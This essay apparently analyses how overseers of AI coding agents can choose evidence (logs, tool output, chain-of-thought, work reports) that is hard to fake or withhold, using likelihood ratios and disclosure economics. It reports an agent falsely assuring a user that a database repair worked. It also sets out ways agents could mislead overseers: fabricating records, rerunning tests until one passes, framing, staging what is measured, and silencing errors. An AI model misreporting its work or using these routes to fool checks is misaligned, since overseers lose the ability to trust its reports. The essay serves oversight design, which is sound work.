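# Choosing evidence for AI oversight by how hard it is to misrepresent

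## The overseer's problem and the kinds of evidence available

Overseeing an AI agent means checking whether it did what someone asked, and did it acceptably. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call other programs until it judges the task finished. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to accept the work, such as a programmer, a reviewer or another AI system. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a report by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines oversight more broadly as "the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties". This definition includes tests before a model's release and investigations after an accident, but overseers most often check finished work.

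Overseers rarely see the work happen. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions in which programmers used coding agents on public software projects. These sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that the user committed to the project. The overseer therefore has to judge from evidence, such as a measurement, a log or the agent's own account. Such evidence may rule out most of the situations in which the agent's claim would be false, or hardly any of them. It also varies in how easily a capable model could make it misleading.

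### The missing tables

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies claims that agents' own records do not support, and it opens with one such case. A user's server was failing with errors about missing database tables. A table holds database entries of one type, and a program must create it with commands in the database language SQL before anything can read from it. The user asked an agent to repair the step that sets up the database. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and told the user that the change "ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them". The indexers were the parts of the program that needed the tables.

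The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back over the routine only after a challenge from the user, and found that it discarded every chunk of SQL because each chunk began with a comment. A comment is a note for human readers that the database ignores, and it usually sits just above the command it describes. The routine's filter was presumably meant to skip the comments, but it discarded the commands too, so the new calls could run without creating any tables.

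The agent made a checkable claim about what the database contained when the indexers started. The edit behind the claim was real, but the database's contents at that moment were not as claimed, and only a restart revealed this.

The published account includes the original errors, the added calls, the quoted assurance, the failed restart and the agent's later diagnosis. Readers can only guess whether the agent ran anything before it made the claim, what any such run returned, and what the agent reasoned and believed.

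### Five formats

An evidence format is a kind of record that an overseer can ask for. The database case can illustrate each of the five main formats if we imagine the missing details.

A raw measurement is a reading of the state of the world that reaches the overseer without passing through the agent. The restart was one. If the user had also queried the database for a list of its tables and got an empty list, that would have been a more direct measurement of the same thing, since error messages are only a symptom.

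Tool output is what a program or service returned when the agent called it. The harness, the software that passes the model's calls to the tools and returns the results, can save this output word for word. Suppose the agent had run the set-up routine once before reporting, and the routine had finished without an error. The output would be genuine, but the routine would quite likely have finished without an error even with the tables missing, since a routine that discards all its commands has little left that can fail.

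An execution trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the responses it got. In the SWE-chat collection, a logging tool from Entire.io that the programmers chose to install saves the prompts, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their results. A trace can reveal omissions that a single output cannot. If the trace of the database repair showed no command that looked at the tables between the edit and the assurance, a reader would know that the agent had claimed a result it never checked.

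A model's chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, needs separate treatment from the rest of the trace, although many engineers count it as part of the trace. The model composes this text, whereas the harness records actions as they occur. Baumann and colleagues have the chain-of-thought for more than 6,600 of their almost 18,000 sessions, but there is no record of whether the database session is among them. Suppose the agent in that session reasoned that the calls run before the indexers start, so the tables would be there. Or suppose it noted that it had tested nothing but that the user wanted the matter closed. It could have made the same edit and given the same assurance in either case.

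The last kind of evidence is the work report, in which the agent tells the overseer what it did and achieved. The sentence about ensuring that tables exist comes from such a report.

| Format | Who records it | Who selects what is shown | Who reads it | In the database case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | The server or database | The overseer, by choosing what to check | The overseer | On record: same errors after the restart. Supposed: an empty list of tables |
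| Tool output | The called program produces it; the harness saves it | The agent, by choosing the command and its settings | The agent first, then anyone who opens the log | Supposed: the set-up routine finishes without an error |
| Execution trace | The harness or a separate logger | Whoever sets up the logging | Mostly reviewers, after the event | On record: the added calls. Supposed: no command that looked at the tables |
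| Chain-of-thought | The model writes it; the harness may save it | The model, and whoever decides whether to keep or display it | Few overseers, unless a monitoring system reads it for them | Supposed: both versions |
| Work report | The agent | The agent | The user, and later agents that resume the work | On record: the assurance |

In practice, overseers tend to read the kinds of evidence near the bottom of that list. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their jobs. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Afterwards they skimmed rationales and summaries of changes, and several assumed that the agent's plan accurately described what it had then done. The main exception was test results, which developers relied on heavily,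 although one said he had the agent run the tests and show him the results. Another participant read and approved every line. It would be rash to generalize from these interviews, because they date from the summer of 2025, twelve of the seventeen people worked for one company, and most had handed over fairly small tasks, which makes close watching less necessary. Still, these were experienced users at well-resourced firms, and less experienced overseers are unlikely to check more.

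### What was done, what resulted, and why

An overseer of the database repair might want to know what the agent did, what state the database was in afterwards, or why the agent said what it said. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

The trace shows that the agent added the calls, but not that the tables exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this distinction in its guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, with the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Yang and colleagues put the database repair in a category for cases where a genuine edit or intermediate check is mistaken for its intended effect.

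The question "why" can be about the code or about the agent. The tables were still missing because of the comment filter, which anyone could confirm by reading the routine or running it. But nothing on record explains why the agent gave an assurance it had not established.

That gap is common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions where a developer pushed back against something the agent had done. The agent had misreported the status of its own work in 22.58 per cent of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of trouble fell. A language model then labelled the causes. For misreporting, about 48 per cent of the labels were "cannot determine". The labels that did name a cause are also uncertain, since the model matched the experts' agreed answer on causes 72 per cent of the time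 and two human experts agreed with each other only 65 per cent of the time. The available causes were things like an ambiguous instruction or acting before gathering enough information. They didn't include motives, so the labels don't show an overseer whether an agent meant to mislead.

Of the five formats, only the chain-of-thought relates at all directly to the agent's reasons. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that monitoring of actions "only observes what a model does, not how it reasons". The experts interviewed for that report disagreed about how much this matters. An overseer can often do without the reasons if monitoring actions and blocking or undoing the suspicious ones is enough to prevent harm. Otherwise, whoever deploys the model needs stronger evidence about the model itself beforehand.

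### Honest error and deception

If the agent believed that its calls would create the tables, its assurance was an honest, if careless, error rather than deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes being wrong, as well as saying something one knows to be false without intending to deceive.

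Some cases fall in between. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to change what its owner believes, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see whether it changes tactics when the owner is plainly sceptical. A coding agent's behaviour could be similarly ambiguous. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may reward responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure than working code. An agent trained that way might end with a confident assurance out of something like habit, without having formed any view about the tables.

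In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set intent aside and look for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. They accept three grounds for saying that a model believes a claim: clear evidence in the text it has just read, what it says when the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or training it could have learned from only by treating the claim as true. An overseer can apply only the first from the transcript alone. The overseer could conclude that the agent knew its assurance was false if a tool had returned an empty list of tables just before, but could not tell either way if the agent had seen only its own edit.

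Sometimes no visible text can show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, distinguished the lies from the honest denials almost perfectly. None of the five formats includes that internal activity.

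Looking for false statements also misses much of what misleads. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in a staffing scenario, involving a worker named Alice, where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the job conflicted. Of 135 agents on open-weight models that pursued a particular task, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected without making any specific false claim. Some disclosed that Alice was badly unprepared but presented this as a chance for her to grow. Only 8 of the 41 false claims were outright inventions. Agents that misdirected often called their own conduct honest, on the ground that they had invented nothing. An overseer who checks only for fabrication, meaning invented records, would pass most of this. An agent can mislead without inventing anything through selection, which shows part of a true record, or framing, which describes a true record as if it showed more than it does.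 The database assurance framed a real edit as a working repair, whether or not the agent believed the repair worked.

An overseer who cannot tell whether an agent is honest or deceptive needs evidence that works for both. Asking an honest agent to look again is a reasonable check, and in the real case the agent did find the fault once the user objected. But an agent that knew the tables were missing and wanted the task closed would respond to the same request with whatever answer served that end. It could also offer to run the set-up routine, knowing that the routine would finish without errors, and avoid listing the tables. Smith and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary measurement and retraining can deal with many bad habits, but that a model that deceives strategically may work to subvert the measurement.

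Guarding only against lies also fails, because it misses honest mistakes. A tamper-proof record of the agent's edits would expose an agent that claimed an edit it never made. It would not reveal the problem with the comment filter, because the agent did make that edit, but the edit did not work.

The restart would expose the failed repair whether the agent had made an honest mistake or told a simple lie, because the missing tables would cause the same errors in both cases. But an agent that expected a restart could have silenced the error messages, and the user would then have had to list the tables to discover the problem. Checks like these let the user reject the repair without knowing the agent's motive. The motive matters when the user decides what to delegate next. An agent that overlooks SQL comments may need better tests, but if an agent lies about results, someone else has to run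 the tests.

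## How much evidence rules out when the presenter can fake it

An empty list of tables would have settled the database case, but the agent's assurance was no evidence either way. Most evidence falls between those extremes. The likelihood ratio measures its constraint, meaning how strongly it rules out the situations in which the claim is false. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a test passes 95 per cent of working repairs and 5 per cent of broken ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19.

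By Bayes's theorem, an overseer should update the odds by multiplying them by the evidence's likelihood ratio. If the overseer starts at even odds, a pass with a ratio of 19 raises them to 19 to 1, or a 95 per cent chance that the repair works. If only one in ten such repairs works, the overseer starts at 1 to 9, and the same pass raises the odds to about 2 to 1, or 68 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however impressive it looks.

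In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good traces the practical use of this factor to Alan Turing's codebreaking in 1941. Good could not see how the weight of a piece of evidence could depend on anything except its probability given guilt and its probability given innocence. The codebreakers took the logarithm of the factor, so that the weights of independent pieces of evidence could be added, and measured it in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. One deciban multiplies them by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. A factor of 19 is nearly 13 decibans.

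How strongly evidence supports a claim usually depends most on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with software that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. Suppose that 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 per cent of spurious ones, because the image generator draws realistic pictures whatever the scan contains. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If the same pictures are instead tested on whether they identify the true image among 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90 per cent of the time and a spurious one 1 per cent, for a ratio of 90.

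### Adding the chance of a fake

The figure of 19 assumes that the overseer sees the result exactly as the test produced it. Now suppose that the agent presents the result and wants approval. Let *a* be the probability of a favourable report when the claim is true, and *b* the probability of an honest favourable report when it is false. When the claim is false and the honest result is unfavourable, the agent passes off a favourable one with probability *f*. This *f* covers both whether the agent tries and whether the fake gets past the overseer. A false claim can therefore produce a favourable report by luck, with probability *b*, or by faking, with probability (1 − *b*)*f*, and the likelihood ratio becomes:

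*a* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose half of 400 repairs are broken and *f* is one half. Of the 200 working repairs, 190 pass. Of the 200 broken ones, 10 pass by luck and 190 fail, but the agent turns 95 of those failures into apparent passes. The overseer sees 190 passes from working repairs and 105 from broken ones, so the ratio drops from 19 to about 1.8.

A better test hardly helps. Even a perfect one, which passes every working repair and no broken one, would have a ratio of 2, because the ratio can never exceed 1/*f*. The numbers here are invented, but the ceiling follows from elementary Bayesian reasoning and applies to any evidence. If a laboratory wrongly reports a DNA match once in every 10,000 comparisons of different people, a reported match cannot multiply the odds by more than 10,000, even for a profile that only one person in a billion has. Kamitani and Shirakawa derive a similar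 limit for AI-generated scientific results. It equals one divided by the chance of a convincing output when the effect is absent, and polishing the output cannot raise it.

A less accurate check might do better if the agent cannot tamper with it. Suppose a simple reading that nobody can fake is favourable for 80 per cent of working repairs and 20 per cent of broken ones, so its ratio is 4. The table compares it with the more accurate test at several values of *f*, starting from even odds.

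| Evidence | Ratio of a favourable report | Chance the claim is true after a favourable report | Chance after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test, *f* = 0 | 19 | 95% | 5% |
| Accurate test, *f* = 0.1 | 6.6 | 87% | 6% |
| Accurate test, *f* = 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 10% |
| Accurate test, *f* = 0.8 | 1.2 | 54% | 21% |
| Crude reading, no faking | 4 | 80% | 20% |

For an overseer deciding whether to trust good news, the crude reading is clearly better evidence than a test the agent can fake half the time. But an unfavourable report from the fakeable test still brings the chance down to 10 per cent, because an agent that could have faked a pass but reports a failure is probably reporting a real one.

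By the standard in Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), one experiment is more informative than another if it lets the decision-maker do at least as well in every decision problem. For two yes-or-no tests of a single claim, the more informative test must move the chance at least as high after good news and at least as low after bad news, as shown in the last two columns of the table. At *f* = 0.5, neither test is more informative than the other by this standard. An overseer who accepts work only when the chance is above 70 per cent needs the crude reading, because the fakeable report never raises the chance that high, while an overseer who abandons a repair only when the chance is below 15 per cent needs the fakeable test.

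With these numbers, the accurate test is better for every purpose while *f* stays below about 0.20, and the crude reading is better for every purpose once *f* exceeds about 0.79. This ranking depends only on how often each one accepts false claims and rejects true ones. Blackwell (1953) proved in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that his ways of comparing experiments all agree when there are only two possibilities to tell apart.

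### Four ways to mislead

*f* covers inventing a record (fabrication), showing only part of one (selection) and overstating what one shows (framing), and these call for different defences. Selection can do as much damage as fabrication. In one of Kamitani and Shirakawa's examples, a generator produces a convincing output one time in 50 when there is nothing to find, and a single convincing result has a ratio of 45. If a researcher tries 20 analyses and reports only the best, the ratio falls to about 2.7. A coding agent could do the same with an unreliable test, without faking any output. If each run has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a broken repair, an agent that reruns a failed test up to 13 times will get a pass to show the overseer nearly half the time.

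*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, describes a less obvious kind of selection, in which a model explains concisely why a security alert is a false alarm but leaves out weak signals that a human analyst would have investigated. The paper also describes an agent that patches a vulnerability and then writes tests that pass. The passing tests are evidence about the behaviour they exercise. If the agent presents them as proof that the vulnerability is gone, it is framing them, because such tests might pass almost as often with the vulnerability still there. The likelihood ratio can therefore be high for the claim that the tested behaviour works but close to 1 for the claim that the vulnerability is gone.

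An agent can also change the thing measured and leave the record accurate. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) takes its main example from car makers that installed devices to lower a vehicle's emissions during tests. The instruments recorded the test emissions correctly, but the emissions controls worked less well on the road. In the database case, an agent could have created empty tables with the expected names. A query would then have listed the tables correctly, but the program might still have failed because they lacked the right columns.

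Even a tamper-proof log would record the staged emissions and the empty tables. The overseer has to measure something that only a real repair would change, or measure when the agent cannot tell it is being tested. An *f* of zero is therefore right for the crude reading in the table only if the agent can neither alter the record nor stage what is being measured.

### What makes faking costly

The skill required is the weakest barrier to faking evidence. A language model can easily write a plausible assurance, while a convincing fake test log needs the right format, timings and error messages. That difference shrinks as models improve, so an overseer who relies on fakes being hard to write will eventually lose that protection.

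Restricting access lasts better, because an agent that cannot write to a record has to break in before it can fake it. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested this with AI agents as the readers of the evidence. An attacker sent false warnings to make them abandon legitimate tasks. When truthful labels showed where a warning came from, three models abandoned 0, 27 and 0 per cent of tasks. When the attacker forged the labels inside the message, the rates were 0, 20 and 7 per cent, so the forgery achieved little. In the traces the researchers inspected, agents checked the warning against the authoritative record of what had been approved. When the attacker could alter that record, the rates rose to between 93 and 100 per cent. The agents were then right to stop, since the approval really had changed. The forged labels failed because the agents checked the record. A reader who trusted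 labels would presumably have done worse, so *f* depends on the reader's habits as well as on the format.

The same experiment shows that evidence is harder to fake when it has to agree with whatever else the overseer can consult. Someone who invents a test log must also explain why the harness recorded no command at the time given in the log. If a fake needs three matching records and each attempt to forge one has an independent one-in-two chance of success, *f* falls to one in eight, but it returns to one half if a single password opens all three.

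A fake that the overseer catches doesn't count as favourable evidence, so catching half of all fakes lowers *f* from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the ratio in the example from 1.8 to 3.3. The risk of being caught may also deter the presenter from faking evidence. Economists have studied deterrence closely, but for senders who care about fines and reputations.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) models a sender who knows some quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants a receiver to believe it is higher. The sender can claim any value, but the penalty rises ever more steeply as the claim moves away from the truth. If there is no penalty, the claim is cheap talk, a statement the sender could make whatever the truth is. If the penalty is prohibitive, the sender can still withhold information but cannot misstate it. Between these extremes, almost every sender exaggerates and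 the receiver discounts accordingly. The receiver can still work out the true quality of senders at the low end from their inflated claims. Senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate, so those of different quality make the same highest claims. Some of this bunching remains however severe the penalty becomes.

If agents behave at all like this, a flawless report deserves particular suspicion, since both good and mediocre work could come with one. The analogy is limited because Kartik's receiver knows the sender's goals and lying costs, while overseers of AI models know neither. Kartik lists three sources of lying costs: penalties after a later check, the work of falsifying, and an aversion to lying. The penalties and the aversion depend on what the agent cares about, which an overseer can only guess. The work of falsifying also depends on how the overseer collects the evidence, so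 the overseer has the most control over it.

Perez-Richet and Skreta study how to design a test when falsifying the results is costly. If the costs are high enough, the designer should set the pass mark well above the standard that matters. A maker of substandard cars would then have to falsify so much that approval isn't worth the expense. Some makers of acceptable cars will also falsify to reach the raised mark, but this does no harm because their cars deserve approval. When falsifying is free, raising the mark achieves nothing, and detecting falsification is the only way to give the receiver useful information. An agent's written assurances are very close to that case.

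### Choosing without knowing *f*

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows *f* for a model more capable than its overseer. Experiments on today's models measure it only for those models. Fakes are also hard to count in principle, because an overseer records each undetected one as favourable evidence. With the unknown *f* in its denominator, the formula could make a guess look more precise than it is.

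More capability could push *f* either way. Better models might be more truthful, in which case *f* would fall by itself. But Kamitani and Shirakawa, replying to a similar hope about scientific output, argue that convincingness comes to track truth only if training ties the two together. When developers train a model against a judge that sees only the output, the model learns to satisfy the judge, and in the limit the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

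The objection holds for exact values, but choosing between formats rarely requires them. I. J. Good regarded probabilities with upper and lower limits as more fundamental than exact ones, and pointed out that judgements of "more than" and "less than" can improve a body of beliefs. In the example, an overseer who wants evidence for accepting work only needs to judge whether *f* is above or below about 0.20.

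Some rankings of evidence don't depend on how capable the model is. If the overseer reads only a test's saved output or only the agent's summary of it, the saved output is at least as hard to fake. Any agent that can corrupt the saved output can also write a summary to match, and agents that can't may still write a false summary. But this argument works only where one format has all the weaknesses of the other. It doesn't apply when comparing a sensor that an intruder could tamper with to a chain-of-thought that a fluent model could slant, and that ranking might reverse as models get better at breaking into systems.

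Bounds on *f* are useful too, though a lower bound is easier to get than an upper one. If testers show that a model can fake a certain report one time in five, the report's ratio cannot exceed 5, and the limit is lower still if the model fakes more often. That is enough to justify distrusting the report, but trusting it requires an upper bound on *f*, and failed attempts at faking provide only a weak one. Even if 60 independent attempts all fail, a rate of about 5 per cent remains compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and then only for that model trying that hard in that setting. The figure is meaningless if the model held back during the tests. For a stronger model, a credible upper bound has to come mainly from the arrangement itself, such as a recorder on a machine the agent cannot reach, and it depends on how well that barrier keeps the agent out.

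Overseers can also check whether they are assuming too small an *f*. Good credits Turing with the result that the factor in favour of a false claim averages exactly 1 if the probabilities are right. An overseer could plant tasks with known broken repairs and average the factors assigned to the reports. In the example with *f* at one half, an overseer who ignored faking would assign 19 to every pass, and the average for broken repairs would be 10 instead of 1. The check works only if the agent treats planted tasks like real ones.

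A ranking does not show whether the best available evidence is good enough. To check this, the overseer can start from the required confidence and use the formula to calculate how much faking is tolerable. Moving from even odds to 95 per cent confidence on one report requires a ratio of at least 19. Even with a flawless test, *f* would then have to stay below about 5 per cent, and the accurate test in the example leaves no room for faking.

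## Evidence that cannot be forged but can be withheld

Suppose a harness on a machine the agent cannot reach saves every test result, so the agent can neither invent nor alter results. The agent can still choose which ones to show. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly using salesmen, company managers and job applicants as examples. They have modelled when a reader can work out the truth from what an interested party leaves out.

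### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe models of cheap talk, such as Crawford and Sobel's of 1982, as ones in which sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver can verify none of it. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain how hard evidence differs. In cheap talk, the sender can choose from the same messages in every state of the world. A message backed by hard evidence is a set of states, and the sender can send it only if the true state is in the set.

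Suppose a repair has a grade from 1 to 4. A sender with a grade 3 repair could prove that the grade is exactly 3 by sending {3}, or only that it is at least 2 by sending {2, 3, 4}. The sender could also send {1, 2, 3, 4}, which amounts to silence, but could not send {4}.

A message of this kind rules out every state outside the set. It does not distinguish between the states inside the set, since a sender in any of them could have sent it. To narrow these down, the receiver has to consider which of those senders would have chosen not to prove more.

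### How silence unravels

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold any piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Grossman published the same result in 1981, and economists call it unraveling.

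For example, suppose the four grades are equally likely, and the receiver rewards each sender with the grade she expects that sender to have.

1. If every sender stays silent, the receiver expects 2.5. Senders with grade 4 do better by proving it.
2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so senders with grade 3 prove theirs too.
3. Silence now means 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so senders with grade 2 also speak up.
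4. Only grade 1 is left, and the receiver can treat silence as proof of it.

Vague messages unravel in the same way. If senders with grades 3 and 4 both proved only that their grade was at least 3, the receiver would expect 3.5, and those with a 4 would gain by proving it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains that no group can stay together in the classic models because some member always strictly prefers to leave.

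The argument needs all of these premises:

- The sender cannot forge evidence and can prove any true grade.
- Proving it costs nothing.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.
- The sender always wants the receiver to think better of the work.
- Any improvement in the receiver's opinion earns the sender a better response.
- The receiver assumes the worst about anything missing.

Even a small cost of proof lets some senders withhold evidence. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and proving it costs 0.1. Senders below 0.2 then stay silent. Their average quality is 0.1, which is also what a sender at exactly 0.2 would have left after paying for the proof, so that sender gains nothing by proving its quality.

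### When the evidence may not exist

The receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence to disclose. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) describe a line of models that began with Dye in 1985 and Jung and Kwon in 1988. In these models, some senders have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that half of all senders hold proof of their quality, and that proof is free to show. Senders with proof will show it if their quality is above some cut-off *t* and stay silent otherwise. The silent group therefore contains every sender without proof, a share of ½ with average quality ½, and the senders who are hiding proof, a share of *t*/2 with average quality *t*/2. A sender exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either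 way, so *t* equals the average quality of the silent group:

*t* = (½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Of 1,000 senders, 500 have no proof and about 207 are withholding it. The receiver cannot tell these two groups apart, so she values all of them at 0.414, including a sender whose proof would show a quality of 0.05.

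Making evidence more widely available reduces withholding only slowly. If a share *u* of senders have no proof, the same calculation gives a cut-off of √*u*/(1 + √*u*). The cut-off is 0.24 when one sender in ten lacks proof and 0.09 when one in a hundred does. A logging system that accidentally loses 1 per cent of its records would thus let senders hide the worst 9 per cent of work.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models a receiver who can never be sure of having seen all the evidence. For example, a new hedge fund trades with internal money before it opens to outside investors, who don't know when that period began. The manager can leave out the early part of the trading record, so investors can't rule out earlier losses, however long the record they see. In the model, some managers still show early bad returns that they could have cut, because if everyone with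 a poor record showed nothing, investors would judge an empty record so harshly that some of these managers would do better to show more. An overseer therefore shouldn't take a few visible failures in a log as a sign that the log is complete.

### Accept or reject

Overseers can often only accept or reject the work, and this can stop unraveling even when everyone knows the evidence exists. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the seller profits only by selling a bundle, and the buyer wants it only if she expects a quality of at least 0.75.

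Every seller with quality above 0.5 can then choose to prove only that quality is at least 0.5. The average in that group is exactly 0.75, so the buyer accepts, and the better sellers have no reason to prove more. Half the bundles she buys fall below the standard she would have applied if she had known their quality.

The same setting also allows full disclosure. If the buyer treats "at least 0.5" as if it meant 0.5, she refuses, and sellers above 0.75 have to prove it. An overseer could encourage such disclosure by announcing the standard of proof in advance and rejecting anything that falls short.

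Assuming the worst is harder when it is unclear what the worst would be. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example in which an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. The voter will re-elect the incumbent unless she is at least 90 per cent sure which challenger to prefer. The incumbent loses by revealing either answer, so silence gives the voter no reason to favour one challenger over the other. An overseer who wants to know which of two components an agent broke could face the same difficulty.

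### One pass out of twenty

An agent can usually choose among many pieces of evidence. The earlier test passes 95 per cent of working repairs and 5 per cent of broken ones. If each run is independent, as it might be when the result depends on timing, a broken repair has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row, and so a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. A working repair is almost certain to pass at least once. If an agent always runs the test 20 times and shows one pass whenever it can, that pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (1/0.64), instead of the 19 it would have from a single run.

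If the overseer saw the other runs too, the full set could count heavily against the repair, even though it includes the same pass. Each pass multiplies the odds by 19 and each failure divides them by 19, so one pass and 19 failures together divide the odds by 19^18.

Asking for more passes helps only if the number required is large enough relative to the number of runs. A broken repair has about a 7.5 per cent chance of passing three or more times in 20 runs, so three passes have a ratio of about 13. If the agent can run the test 50 times, the chance rises to 46 per cent and the ratio drops to about 2.

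### How people select and read evidence

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this kind of selection on 414 students from Columbia and New York University. Each urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw its colour and the letters on some balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls carried an A, 25 per cent a B, 20 per cent a C and 10 per cent a D. In a yellow urn, the shares were 10, 20, 25 and 45 per cent. The sender could show some of the drawn balls to the receiver but couldn't misstate a letter. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

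Senders could show at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. They had either as many balls as they were allowed to show, or 10, or 50, and both players knew the numbers. Each student played 30 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 15.

When senders had no spare balls, they showed only about two thirds of the number permitted. With 10 or 50 balls, they showed between 95 and 100 per cent, because they nearly always had good ones to pick. Forcing them to show the full number in those cases would have made almost no difference.

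Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, the average guess was 82 per cent, which is what Bayes's theorem gives for an A that the sender had to show. When the sender had 50 balls, the average guess after an A fell to 64 per cent. But 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99 per cent of the time. If every sender had shown the best ball, an A would have given receivers almost no information, and the right guess would have been about 50 per cent. Some did not, so an A was slightly more informative, but guesses in this version were still about ten percentage points too high on average. Receivers made errors of similar size when evidence was hidden, but selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

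A wider choice of evidence didn't always leave receivers worse informed. When senders could show three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.59 with three balls to choose from, 0.62 with ten and 0.15 with fifty. A larger pool makes it easier for a sender with a yellow urn to find As, so an A becomes weaker evidence for red. But a poor selection becomes stronger evidence for yellow, because a sender who can find nothing better than Cs among ten balls very probably has a yellow urn. With fifty balls, almost every sender could find three As, so showing them was only weak evidence for red.

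Farina and colleagues call some senders "deception averse" because they showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. With three balls to show, these senders made up 9 per cent of those who had ten balls and 17 per cent of those who had fifty. They earned less than the senders who always showed their best balls, and they made the evidence more informative than it would have been if every sender had maximized their earnings.

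### Deciding what to check

The most direct remedy for selection is to demand every run. The overseer then needs a count of the runs from a source other than the agent. Without one, the overseer is in the same position as the hedge fund's investors. The overseer can also fix the test, the version of the code and the number of runs beforehand, so that the agent has nothing to choose from afterwards. Farina and colleagues compare this to a recruiter who tells candidates which parts of their work history to report. They warn that fixing the choice beforehand can also lose information, because what an agent freely chooses from a moderately sized pool can be revealing.

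A third option is to ask for more evidence. In the experiment, letting senders with ten balls show three instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. It did not help with fifty balls, where the correlations were 0.23 and 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer who cannot read more might ask for a summary of the whole record in a fixed form, much as regulators require nutrition labels on food. But a summary loses detail, and the overseer would need some way to verify it.

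An overseer who has time for only one check must decide who chooses it. Glazer and Rubinstein study a speaker whose request depends on two facts, only one of which the listener can check. In their first example, each fact has a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if the values add up to at least 1. If she ignores the speaker and accepts whenever the first value is at least ½, she is wrong a quarter of the time. She does better if she lets the speaker choose which fact to show and accepts if its value is at least ⅔, a higher threshold that allows for his selection. Her error rate then falls to one sixth.

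No other rule does better in this example. To prove this, Glazer and Rubinstein compare a speaker who deserves acceptance with two who do not, each of whom matches the deserving speaker on one of the facts. Both undeserving speakers can copy what the deserving one says, so the listener must either refuse the deserving speaker or check a fact on which one of the undeserving speakers will pass. Whatever rule she uses, her chances of error in the three cases add up to at least 1, so better questions cannot eliminate the errors that limited checking causes.

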